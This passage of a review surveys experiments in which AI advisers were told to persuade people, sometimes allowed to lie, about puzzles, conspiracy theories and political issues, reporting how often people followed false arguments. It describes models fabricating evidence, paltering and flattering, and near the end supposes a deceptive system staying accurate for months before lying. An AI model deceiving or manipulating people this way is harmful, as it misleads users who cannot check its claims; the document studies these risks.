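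In many of these experiments the adviser gives an answer but no argument. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged the direction of moving dots with the help of seven artificial advisers, which gave only a judgement and a level of confidence. Participants saw the right answer after every trial. They learned to rely more on some advisers than others, but still gave their own judgement too much weight, which made them less accurate.

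Without feedback, people can still learn something from how often an adviser agrees with them. Suppose there are two possible answers, the person is right with probability a, the adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are unrelated. They agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

People without feedback can use agreement to judge an adviser's accuracy. If a person is right 70% of the time, an adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with them on 62% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, found that people do learn this way. Their 46 participants judged which of two boxes held more dots, over 500 trials with four advisers. The accurate advisers influenced participants more, and feedback made no clear difference. But agreement is a poor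 guide if the adviser shares the person's mistakes. In a second experiment, people without feedback rated advisers who often agreed with them as more competent, whether or not those advisers were accurate.

An adviser's agreement with you is also a poor guide to their accuracy when you know little about the subject. In one of the experiments that Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) report in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, people decided whether historical events happened before or after a given year. They answered 15 questions with each of two advisers, who were right 80% and 59% of the time, and then chose which one to consult. They chose the better adviser 67% of the time with feedback, but only 45% of the time without it, which is no better than chance. On their own, people got only about 59% of these questions right, so the better adviser agreed with them just four percentage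 points more often than the worse one. That difference is almost impossible to notice in 15 questions.

### Thirty questions and five rounds of advice

Jones and colleagues wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when somebody in a canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it into the water. It goes down, because the rock displaces its own weight of water while it is in the canoe but only its own volume once it sinks. When 90 students tried out the questions, only 19% got this one right. Across all 30 questions they were right 47% of the time, though their average confidence was 64%.

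Participants first answered all the questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser and answered each again. The first four rounds gave the adviser a track record, using two questions that the participant had confidently answered correctly and two that they had confidently answered wrongly. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four rounds, a mixed adviser in two and an unhelpful adviser in none.

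The fifth round tested how much the adviser's record mattered. Whatever its record, the adviser now argued against the person's first answer. In the first two experiments, half the participants' first answers in this round were wrong, so the adviser was right about half the time.

The adviser in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to persuade people of the assigned answer and to build rapport, and they allowed it to lie. They introduced it to participants only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct. Conversations could last up to five minutes but averaged just over one minute in the first experiment.

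### How many people would switch anyway?

For the final round of the first two experiments, the researchers chose a question on which the person had been very unsure, with an average confidence of just over 20%. People that unsure often switch answers by chance, so the baseline described earlier, (1 − c)/2, matters a great deal here. It assumes that a person with confidence c has a settled answer with probability c and otherwise guesses, and that half of those guesses land on the other option.

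Suppose 100 people say, with 20% confidence, that the water level in the pool goes up. By this formula, (1 − 0.2)/2, or 40%, of them would switch to "down" by chance. If 61 switch after talking to an adviser, the adviser changed the answers of only 21 people, about a third of the 60 who would otherwise have kept theirs. If all 100 had been 95% confident, only two or three would have switched by chance.

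This baseline is an assumption, since none of the four experiments had a group that just answered the questions twice. Real switching could be rarer, because people who guess may repeat their first guess. It could also be more common, because some people may choose 50% on the scale to mean they have no idea, and the formula would treat them as half sure.

### A bad record, with and without feedback

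The 123 psychology students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation. The 128 in the second did not.

| Adviser's record in the first four rounds | Adopted its answer in the final round, with feedback | Adopted its answer in the final round, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

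With feedback, people relied less on the adviser that had always been wrong than on the one that had always been right (p = 0.005). But even the always-wrong adviser persuaded 61% of the people it advised, significantly more than the chance baseline of about 40%. When asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life, these participants averaged only 2.5 out of 7. They also could not tell why it had been wrong, and rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely.

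Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times in a row. People's trust was high from the start and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes. This fits Yaniv and Kleinberger's finding that reputations are easier to lose than to gain.

The conversations did not make people more accurate on the final question. In the first experiment, 51% were right before the conversation and 47% after it, while their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%. The design explains part of this. Let a be the share of people who start out right, f the share who switch when the adviser defends a wrong answer, and t the share who switch when it defends the right one. The share who end up right is

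a(1 − f) + (1 − a)t

If everybody had switched answers, accuracy would have fallen from 51% to 49%. When about half of people start out right, accuracy can rise noticeably only if people switch more often when the other answer is true than when it is false. They switched 76% of the time when it was true and 82% when it was false, a difference that could easily be chance. So people became much more confident without getting better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

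### Why people did not notice the bad adviser

The second experiment seems to contradict Pescetelli and Yeung, whose participants learned about their advisers without feedback. One reason may be that four rounds are far fewer than 500 trials. Another possible reason is that Jones and colleagues had made agreement useless as a clue. Every adviser agreed with the person in two of the first four rounds and disagreed in the other two, and the person had been confident each time. When a is one half in the formula for agreement, the result is one half whatever the adviser's accuracy.

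People could therefore have identified the bad adviser only from its arguments or from inside knowledge of the subject. They might do better on topics they know well. But the situation was not entirely artificial, because people's confidence was a poor guide to the right answer across all the questions. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

The arguments contained clues to whether the AI was right. An AI model that sorted the transcripts found false statements in 94% of the conversations where the AI defended a wrong answer and 7% of those where it defended a right one. The AI also used less mathematics when it was wrong. People without feedback noticed some of these clues. In the first round of the second experiment, the adviser persuaded 88% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 54% when it was wrong. Afterwards, people reported that the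 helpful adviser had made fewer incorrect statements than the unhelpful one.

Yet they trusted the unhelpful adviser just as much in the final round. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer when the adviser challenged it, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. They may have needed somebody else to confirm that the adviser had been wrong before drawing that conclusion.

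### A bare answer against a conversation

In the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to either conversations or bare hints, which stated an answer without reasons. They also randomly varied whether students received feedback and whether the adviser was always right or always wrong in the first four rounds.

They also made the final round much harder for the adviser. It now covered the question that each person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so anyone who switched gave up a correct one.

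| What people received | Gave up a right answer, adviser always right before | Gave up a right answer, adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of people and hints persuaded 17% (p < 0.001), compared with a chance baseline of about 3%. The hint result measures deference alone. About one person in six gave up a correct answer, despite being almost certain of it, because an AI system had stated the opposite.

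The 25-point gap between hints and conversations reflects more than the exchange itself, because conversations also gave people reasons. The researchers also described the hint as coming from "an experimental AI assistant", which may have sounded less trustworthy than "an advisor", the description used for the conversations. A third group that read one written argument would have shown how much the reasons contributed. In the conspiracy experiments, a single message of this kind had most of the effect of a full dialogue, so reasons may well explain most of the gap here too.

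Other evidence from the transcripts also doesn't settle what effect the exchange had. Longer conversations were not more persuasive in any of the experiments, but this may be because people who resist keep talking for longer. Advisers that flattered the person in their first message succeeded more often, even after accounting for what the person had said first. However, flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the success.

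### Feedback can make a false answer more persuasive

The third experiment confirmed that people learn from an adviser's record only if they get feedback. But feedback did not protect people on average, because it made them less likely to give up right answers when the adviser had been wrong before and more likely to when it had been right. In conversations with feedback, people gave up right answers 21% of the time if the adviser had been wrong before and 67% if it had been right, an average of 44%. Without feedback, the average was 43%.

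People had good reason to trust an adviser after watching it get four difficult questions right, but they were misled because the researchers had arranged for it to get the fifth wrong. Feedback helps people only if an adviser's past accuracy predicts its future accuracy. A system that is accurate on questions people can check may not be accurate on those they can't.

A good record might persuade people because conversation leads them to trust the adviser as they would a person, or simply because they learn that its answers tend to be right, as they would with a thermometer. Jones and colleagues favour the second, simpler explanation because a good record also made hints more persuasive. Going by the percentages in the table, a good record multiplied the odds of switching by about eight in conversations and five with hints, and their planned test found no reliable difference between the two.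 But the record raised switching by 46 percentage points in conversations and only 19 with hints. Changes in confidence also suggest that the record mattered more in conversations, though this result was barely significant (p = 0.049). The experiment doesn't rule out that conversation builds some extra trust.

### Other people as advisers

For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited 386 American adults through Prolific. Some received advice from GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4.5, and others from fellow participants. These human advisers had just answered the same questions and received the same instructions to persuade as the AI. Everyone who received advice got feedback, and the advisers had been right in either all or half of the first four rounds.

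Across all five rounds, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. These figures include rounds in which the adviser defended the person's own answer. When the adviser disagreed with the person in the first round, the AI persuaded 83% of people and the human advisers 50%.

A record of being right made the AI more persuasive but had no clear effect for human advisers. In the final round, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

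The human advisers often explained their answers badly, which may be why a good record did not help them. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One of them wrote that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Anyone who reads that has good reason to doubt the adviser, even after four right answers.

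The experiment therefore compares a knowledgeable AI system with strangers who knew no more than the people they were advising. Human experts might have done much better. But weak motivation probably does not explain the whole gap. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), human persuaders had an incentive to succeed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still persuaded more people, towards both right and wrong answers.

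It also seems unlikely that people followed the AI just because they believed it was an AI. The researchers did not tell people whether their adviser was an AI or a human. When people guessed afterwards, 94% of those who had talked to the AI were right, but about half of those who had talked to a human thought it was an AI, so they did no better than chance. In the final round, human advisers persuaded 51% of the people who took them for an AI and 47% of those who took them for a human, which is not a reliable difference. This is weaker evidence than an experiment with randomly assigned labels would give, because people guessed after the conversations and the quality of the advice may have influenced their guesses.

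### When the truth had an advantage

To measure the AI's truth advantage, Jones and colleagues combined 677 rounds from the four experiments. In each of these rounds, the AI disagreed with the person and its record gave no clue whether it was right. It persuaded people 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong (p = 0.011).

This advantage depended almost entirely on people's initial confidence. According to the researchers' statistical model, it was about one percentage point for people who started out 50% confident and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. The difference came mainly from people who were right at first. The model predicts that the AI would talk 82% of them out of the right answer if they were 50% confident, and 60% if they were 90% confident. People who started out wrong were almost as easy to persuade when they were confident as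 when they were not.

So confidence protected right answers better than wrong ones, perhaps because people who are confidently right often know something that contradicts a false argument. But the protection was weak, since most people who were 90% confident in a right answer still gave it up. It also does little for people who ask an AI system because they are unsure about a subject.

Hints gave the truth no advantage. In the first four rounds of the third experiment, hints to people without feedback changed 25% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones, while conversations changed 81% and 48%. The difference makes sense, because a hint gives people nothing to check except the answer itself. But the advisers' records partly confound the comparison, since an adviser that was right in one of these rounds had been right in all the earlier ones too. In the first round, before any adviser had a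 record, conversations gave the truth no clear advantage in this experiment either (65% against 59%).

Some of the AI's truth advantage may exist only because it sometimes gave up defending a wrong answer. One question was about when a sourdough starter half fills its jar if it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The right answer is day 9. When the AI had to argue for day 5, it admitted that it was wrong in 54% of conversations. Across all the questions, the AI gave up in 8% of conversations when it was defending a wrong answer, but only once in 1,467 conversations when it was defending a right one. Without the rounds in which it gave up, the overall truth advantage is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053), though the link with confidence becomes stronger. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that caused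 the most trouble.

In the fourth experiment, where most people were confident, human advisers had a larger truth advantage than the AI. In the final round, the human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. They did worst when they had to defend a wrong answer they had rejected earlier, so part of their truth advantage may come from being bad at lying.

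Half the people started that round with the right answer, so the formula for final accuracy gives about 58% for those with an AI adviser and 66% for those with a human one. The human advisers were less persuasive, but the people they advised ended up more accurate because they were misled less often. The difference between the two truth advantages is not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the higher accuracy with human advisers could be due to chance. But the comparison shows why the AI's greater influence is not evidence that it improved people's judgement.

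### Students, retired models and permission to lie

The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, mostly women, with an average age of about 21. Nobody received a bonus for right answers, so some may not have tried very hard. The fourth experiment used a wider group of adults and confirmed that people with feedback respond to an AI adviser's record. It had no group without feedback, so the finding that people cannot spot a bad adviser without feedback comes only from the student experiments.

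More expertise may not make people harder to persuade. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers at first, but the AI persuaded them just as easily. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted somewhat better. Only 3% of the expertise ratings were at the highest level, so the experiments provide little evidence about real specialists.

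Researchers can no longer repeat the first three experiments exactly, because OpenAI shut down GPT-4.5 on 14 July 2025, according to the company's *Deprecations* page. OpenAI plans to retire the fourth experiment's version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. Researchers can rerun the published design with newer models, but if the results differ, they will not be able to tell whether the model or the participants caused the difference.

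How far the results apply depends most on the AI's instructions. An ordinary assistant tries to give the right answer, and its mistakes are usually accidental. It may express doubt or correct itself when a user objects, while this adviser was told never to change its answer and was allowed to invent facts. The finding that 89% of people followed an always-wrong adviser therefore shows what could happen if a system tried to mislead people who had no way to check its answers. It does not estimate how often people accept an ordinary assistant's mistakes.

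Even for that case, the experiments may understate the danger. The researchers chose the false answers, and some, like day 5 for the sourdough, were very hard to defend. A system with its own reasons to deceive could choose falsehoods easier to defend. It could also be accurate for months before it lied, and the third experiment suggests that this would make people more likely to believe the lie.

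## When the AI argues for false or one-sided claims

Jones and colleagues allowed their adviser to lie, but only about puzzles that few participants had strong feelings about. In other experiments, AI systems have argued for conspiracy theories, for one side of a political issue, or for wrong answers that cost people money. These experiments leave little doubt that AI can move people towards falsehoods. The results are less consistent on whether AI can move people towards the truth more easily than towards falsehoods.

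### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what somebody believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the aim, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the other person's scrutiny. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

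Researchers cannot directly observe whether a message bypassed someone's reasoning, but they can check whether people moved towards a false belief, count the AI's false claims, and note whether the AI hid its aim. These measures can disagree. An AI that repeats a common error in good faith moves people towards a false belief without manipulating them, and an AI may manipulate a sceptic by lying even if the sceptic's beliefs don't change. Akbulut and colleagues therefore separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome.

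Researchers at Google DeepMind ran an experiment with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Two groups discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting people to put more money into a risky fund. For one group, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. For the other, they told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

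In the policy conversations, manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was not. Both versions of the model changed people's policy views more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief. The instruction to manipulate did make a difference on some measures in the other two subjects, so the techniques are not always useless, but their frequency is a poor predictor of how many people will change their minds.

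These experiments don't measure whether the AI moved people towards false beliefs, because the researchers had invented the funds and supplements and no choice was wrong. They also can't show how much hiding the goal adds to persuasion, since the model hid its goal in both conditions. The best evidence on that comes from *Just the Facts*, in which Costello and colleagues warned people in one condition that the AI would try to change their minds. The conversations probably kept most of their effect despite the warning, so an AI system may not need to hide its aim to be persuasive.

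### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

In the earlier conspiracy experiments, the AI argued only against the theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had it argue for them too. Across four studies, 3,996 American adults named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI model that argued either for the theory or against it. They chose unsure people so that both groups would be alike. If the AI had argued against the theory with believers and for it with sceptics, any difference in the results could have come from differences between the participants.

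Three of the four studies instructed the model to argue as a confident expert and allowed it to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. Participants sent an average of four or five messages per conversation. An automated check against the web classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so when a participant's belief in a theory rose, the theory was nearly always false.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against it |
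|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points |

In the first two studies, the AI was about as good at promoting a theory as at debunking one. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, because the standard model already argued for the theory in 97% of conversations. The fourth study also included GPT-5.2, which followed the instruction to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in most of the rest. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

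None of the studies had a control group that talked about something unrelated. The 25.7-point gap between the two groups in the first study doesn't depend on having one, but working out how much the AI raised belief and how much it lowered it does. In *Just the Facts*, people who had an unrelated chat lowered their ratings by 1.4 points. If ratings would have fallen by the same amount here, the AI raised belief by 15.0 points rather than 13.6, and lowered it by 10.7 rather than 12.1. The drift was probably smaller here, because participants started near the middle of the scale, while those in *Just the Facts* started at 82 on average. But a difference of a few points between the effects of promoting and debunking, in either direction, would be hard to detect with this design.

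Debunking did produce more large changes of mind. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. But the scale may explain some of this, because people started at 55 on average and so had more room to fall than to rise. Someone who started at 65, for example, could not rise by 40 points.

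### How people rated the misleading AI

People in the first study rated the AI more highly when it was misleading them. They gave its arguments 4.1 out of 5 when it promoted the theory and 3.8 when it debunked it, and they said it gave them more new information (6.2 against 5.1 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative and no more biased. Their trust in AI in general rose after both conversations, but slightly more after the misleading one (0.52 against 0.37 points on a seven-point scale). The second study had similar results, though the difference in trust was not quite significant.

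According to one sentence in the paper, people rated the debunking AI more highly across all four studies combined. That sentence contradicts the abstract and the separate results, and may be a mistake.

Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the debunking AI had to contradict them while the other AI agreed with them. This alone may explain why the other AI got higher ratings. Even so, people's satisfaction with an AI adviser is a poor sign that it is telling them the truth.

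### Corrections and public posts

Everyone who had talked to the promoting AI then learned that it had probably given them false information. They also had a second conversation, with a GPT-4o model that had read the first one and rebutted its false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after the AI argued for the claim and fell to 10% after the correction.

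So people don't hold on to a belief they formed ten minutes earlier once they learn that its source is unreliable. A correction like this would be rare outside an experiment. It was immediate, addressed the specific claims each person had heard, and came from a model that had seen the instructions to mislead. The studies don't show how well a general correction would work weeks later, when the person may have repeated the claim to others.

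In the fourth study, people also wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would probably post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Promotion had much less effect. The share who would post in support rose by 4 to 9 points with Claude, Gemini and Grok, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

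Beliefs had moved about equally far in both directions, so the gap in posting must have another cause. Debunking made people less willing to post in support of a theory even when their belief in it had not changed. Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, because being wrong in public can damage their reputation. The posts were imaginary, however, and people may be less careful on a real platform.

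### Restricting the AI to true statements

In the third study, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The share of false claims in its arguments for a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The effect of those arguments on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while debunking worked about as well as before.

There were two reasons for the drop. In 14.8% of conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory, and often it ended up arguing against it once it had set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. For the average over all conversations to be a rise of 4.55 points, belief must have risen in the others by about

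(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8 points

The restriction therefore reduced the AI's effect by about 4.1 points through weaker arguments and another 3.3 because the model sometimes changed sides. When the researchers excluded conversations in which the model refused to promote the theory, debunking was still more effective, but only by about three points (p = 0.045).

A rise of nearly eight points is large for an AI system that mostly told the truth. The system did this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would have explained them, a practice known as paltering. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in the first two studies, promotion raised belief by about 11 points. Counting false claims would therefore miss much of the manipulation. The quotation checks in the hidden-story debates had the same weakness.

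The researchers recruited people for each study separately rather than randomly assigning them across the studies. People in the third study were about 48 years old on average, compared with 59 in the first two. Debunking worked equally well on all three groups, so differences between the participants probably do not explain the result.

The restriction also doesn't protect against somebody who wants to mislead, because that person writes the instructions and can leave it out. The developer would have to impose it, as apparently happened with GPT-5.2. When told to promote a theory, that model made false claims 3.6% of the time, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro.

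### More facts, fewer of them true

The claims people make in support of political opinions can be true or false, though the opinions themselves seldom are. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. They then checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

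The researchers first compared a conversation with a fixed 200-word message. The conversation was 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. The message therefore had 71% and 66% of the conversation's effect, not far from the 79% in *Just the Facts*, so the two experiments agree better than their headline results suggest. Because this one had far more participants, it leaves little doubt that conversation adds something. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and must have contained many more claims than the message, so the extra effect may come from more information instead of the chance to reply.

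A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. By contrast, the reduction in conspiracy belief found in 2024 had not shrunk significantly after two months. Perhaps people usually hear fewer arguments about the moon landing than about taxes, or perhaps a belief that has lost its supporting evidence is harder to rebuild than a political preference.

The researchers also varied how the models argued. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points on average, compared with 10.6 for models told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Seven other strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values, were less persuasive than the focus on facts and evidence. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

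The extra claims were less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under the other instructions and 62% under the instruction to use facts. For GPT-4.5, the figure fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. (The researchers counted a claim as accurate if an AI fact-checker with web access gave it more than 50 out of 100. Its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.)

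The percentages understate how much misinformation people received, because the number of claims rose too. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. If we take 25 and 10 as round figures, accurate claims per conversation roughly double, from about 8 to 15 or 16, and inaccurate claims more than quadruple, from about 2 to 9 or 10.

The false claims may not be what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-405B was no more persuasive when told to use fabricated information than when told simply to use information. They think the inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of making so many claims. Their test was weak, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The conspiracy experiments offer similar evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims less than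 half as often as Gemini 3 Pro but raised belief by more, though a comparison of two models proves little.

The link between facts and persuasion may also depend on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction about facts to newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people, on immigrants' college fees and the minimum wage. The instruction made no difference overall. In the second experiment, it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive but nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, which moved 20% of people to the assigned side with a plain instruction and 11% with the one about facts. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive. People moved most in conversations where the AI urged them to take action, such as signing a petition, though the researchers did not vary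 this at random.

### Selecting replies that persuade people

Hackenburg and colleagues also came closer than any of the debate experiments to optimising an AI system against human judgement. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move, then used it to select the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The method resembles the best-of-N selection in the hidden-story debates, but the predictor here was trained on people's actual reactions.

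With open-source models, selection increased the AI's effect on opinion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With selection, a small model that can run on a laptop became as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training would have moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims would have been inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

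Selection alone slightly reduced accuracy in the political conversations, whereas in the hidden-story debates it improved both sides and made the AI judge more accurate. The political conversations had only one advocate, so only the person listening could object to an invented statistic.

### Personal information in live debates

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran 600 debates on topics such as school uniforms for *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. The 900 participants each argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or another person. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the opponent's side, and there was no separate judge. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

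GPT-4 with this information did best. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than when two people debated without personal information. Leaving out ties, this means GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent about 64% of the time (1.81 / 2.81). Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a person's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment found no evidence that people made use of the information.

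The experiment no longer establishes that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. The paper originally reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without it (p = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that finding in September 2026. The recalculated difference in the odds is 49%, with a 95% interval from −3% to +128% (p = 0.07). One version of GPT-4 beat people significantly and the other did not, but, as in the experiment on unfamiliar science, this does not show that the two versions differ from each other.

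Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample and tried three ways of personalising, including training on people's demographic data. On average this added 0.4 percentage points, and none of the methods added more than one. Personal details therefore seem to matter less than what the AI says, at least for short conversations between strangers. (Answering the reasons that a person has just given is a different kind of tailoring, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that it matters more.)

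GPT-4 still has an advantage over people in the corrected result, and later work has found larger advantages for AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI moved opinions on British policy by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary online workers did, and by 5.6 points more than workers selected for being persuasive.

### True and false answers for money

Experiments on political opinion cannot compare persuasion for true claims with persuasion for false ones, because nobody can say which opinion is true. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* avoids this problem by using a quiz with known answers. In the main experiment, 888 people answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for getting them right. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet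 or a person, who argued for a randomly assigned answer to each question, right or wrong. Human persuaders earned money whenever the quiz taker chose that answer. A second experiment used the model DeepSeek v3.

People working alone were right 70.2% of the time in the first experiment and 75.3% in the second.

| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
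|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2 points) | 55.1% (−15.1 points) |
| Paid human persuaders | 78.0% (+7.8 points) | 62.4% (−7.8 points) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 83.6% (+8.3 points) | 57.8% (−17.5 points) |

Claude was better than paid people at leading others to both right and wrong answers. Averaged over both kinds of question, people advised by Claude were right 68.8% of the time, slightly less often than people with no adviser. As in consultancy, an adviser assigned to a random side lowers accuracy when most people would have been right anyway.

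People became harder to persuade as the quiz went on, but only with the AI persuaders. Claude's success fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question when it argued for wrong answers, and hardly at all when it argued for right ones. Quiz takers who had firmly rejected one of its false answers went along with it less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). This suggests that some people can learn from a dishonest adviser's arguments to trust it less. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues failed to do this without feedback. However, people who catch a lie may know more about the subjects and so be harder to persuade anyway.

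Claude may have been more persuasive than people partly because of its tone. It used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than the human persuaders did, and persuaders who used more of these words were more successful. The words add no information about the question. The experiment doesn't establish that they made Claude more persuasive, but if they did, some of the persuasion was closer to manipulation than to argument, even on the questions where Claude was right.

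### Does the truth have an advantage?

In the quiz, Claude corrected a larger share of the people who would have been wrong than it misled of those who would have been right. About 70 of every 100 people working alone were right, so only the other 30 could be corrected. Claude moved people 12.2 percentage points towards right answers and 15.1 towards wrong ones, which means it corrected 41% of those it could have corrected (12.2 / 29.8) and misled 22% of those it could have misled (15.1 / 70.2). The percentage points alone would suggest that it was more persuasive when arguing for wrong answers. DeepSeek and the human persuaders also corrected a larger share than they misled (34% against 23% for DeepSeek, and 26% against 11% for the humans).

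Costello and colleagues found no such advantage on average when the AI was free to lie. Jones and colleagues found that the truth has an advantage mainly with people who are already confident in their answer, which may explain the difference. The conspiracy experiments included only people who were unsure, while many of the quiz takers presumably knew some of the answers. If this explanation is right, any advantage the truth has in a conversation with a single AI system comes mostly from what the person already knows.

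Some of the advantage may also come from models arguing better for what they already believe, a tendency studied in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. That tendency does not seem to have mattered much in the conspiracy experiments, where GPT-4o promoted theories about as well as it debunked them, with or without its safeguards.

None of these results contradicts the claim behind AI debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In a one-sided conversation, only the listener can refute the lie. The experiment on unfamiliar science comes closest to showing what an opponent changes, because it used the same model and questions for one-sided conversations and debates. Claude alone talked people out of right answers as easily as wrong ones, but after a debate between two copies of Claude, people gave up wrong answers much more readily than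 right ones.

The corrections in the conspiracy experiments can be seen as a debate opponent's late reply, and they completely reversed the effect of the lies. But they came last, and the researchers had already told people that the first AI had probably misled them. A fair test would also have some people hear a truthful conversation followed by a rebuttal from an AI that is free to invent evidence. If their beliefs swung back just as far, the corrections would be evidence only that people tend to believe whoever spoke last.

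## What people keep after the conversation ends: skill, confidence and doubt

Nearly all the experiments so far scored people on the question they had just discussed with an AI system or seen debated. A right answer may mean that they reasoned well, or only that they remembered what the AI told them. The difference matters when the AI is absent or wrong. The drop in conspiracy beliefs that lasted two months leaves the same uncertainty, because a lasting change of mind about one claim doesn't show that people have become better at judging others.

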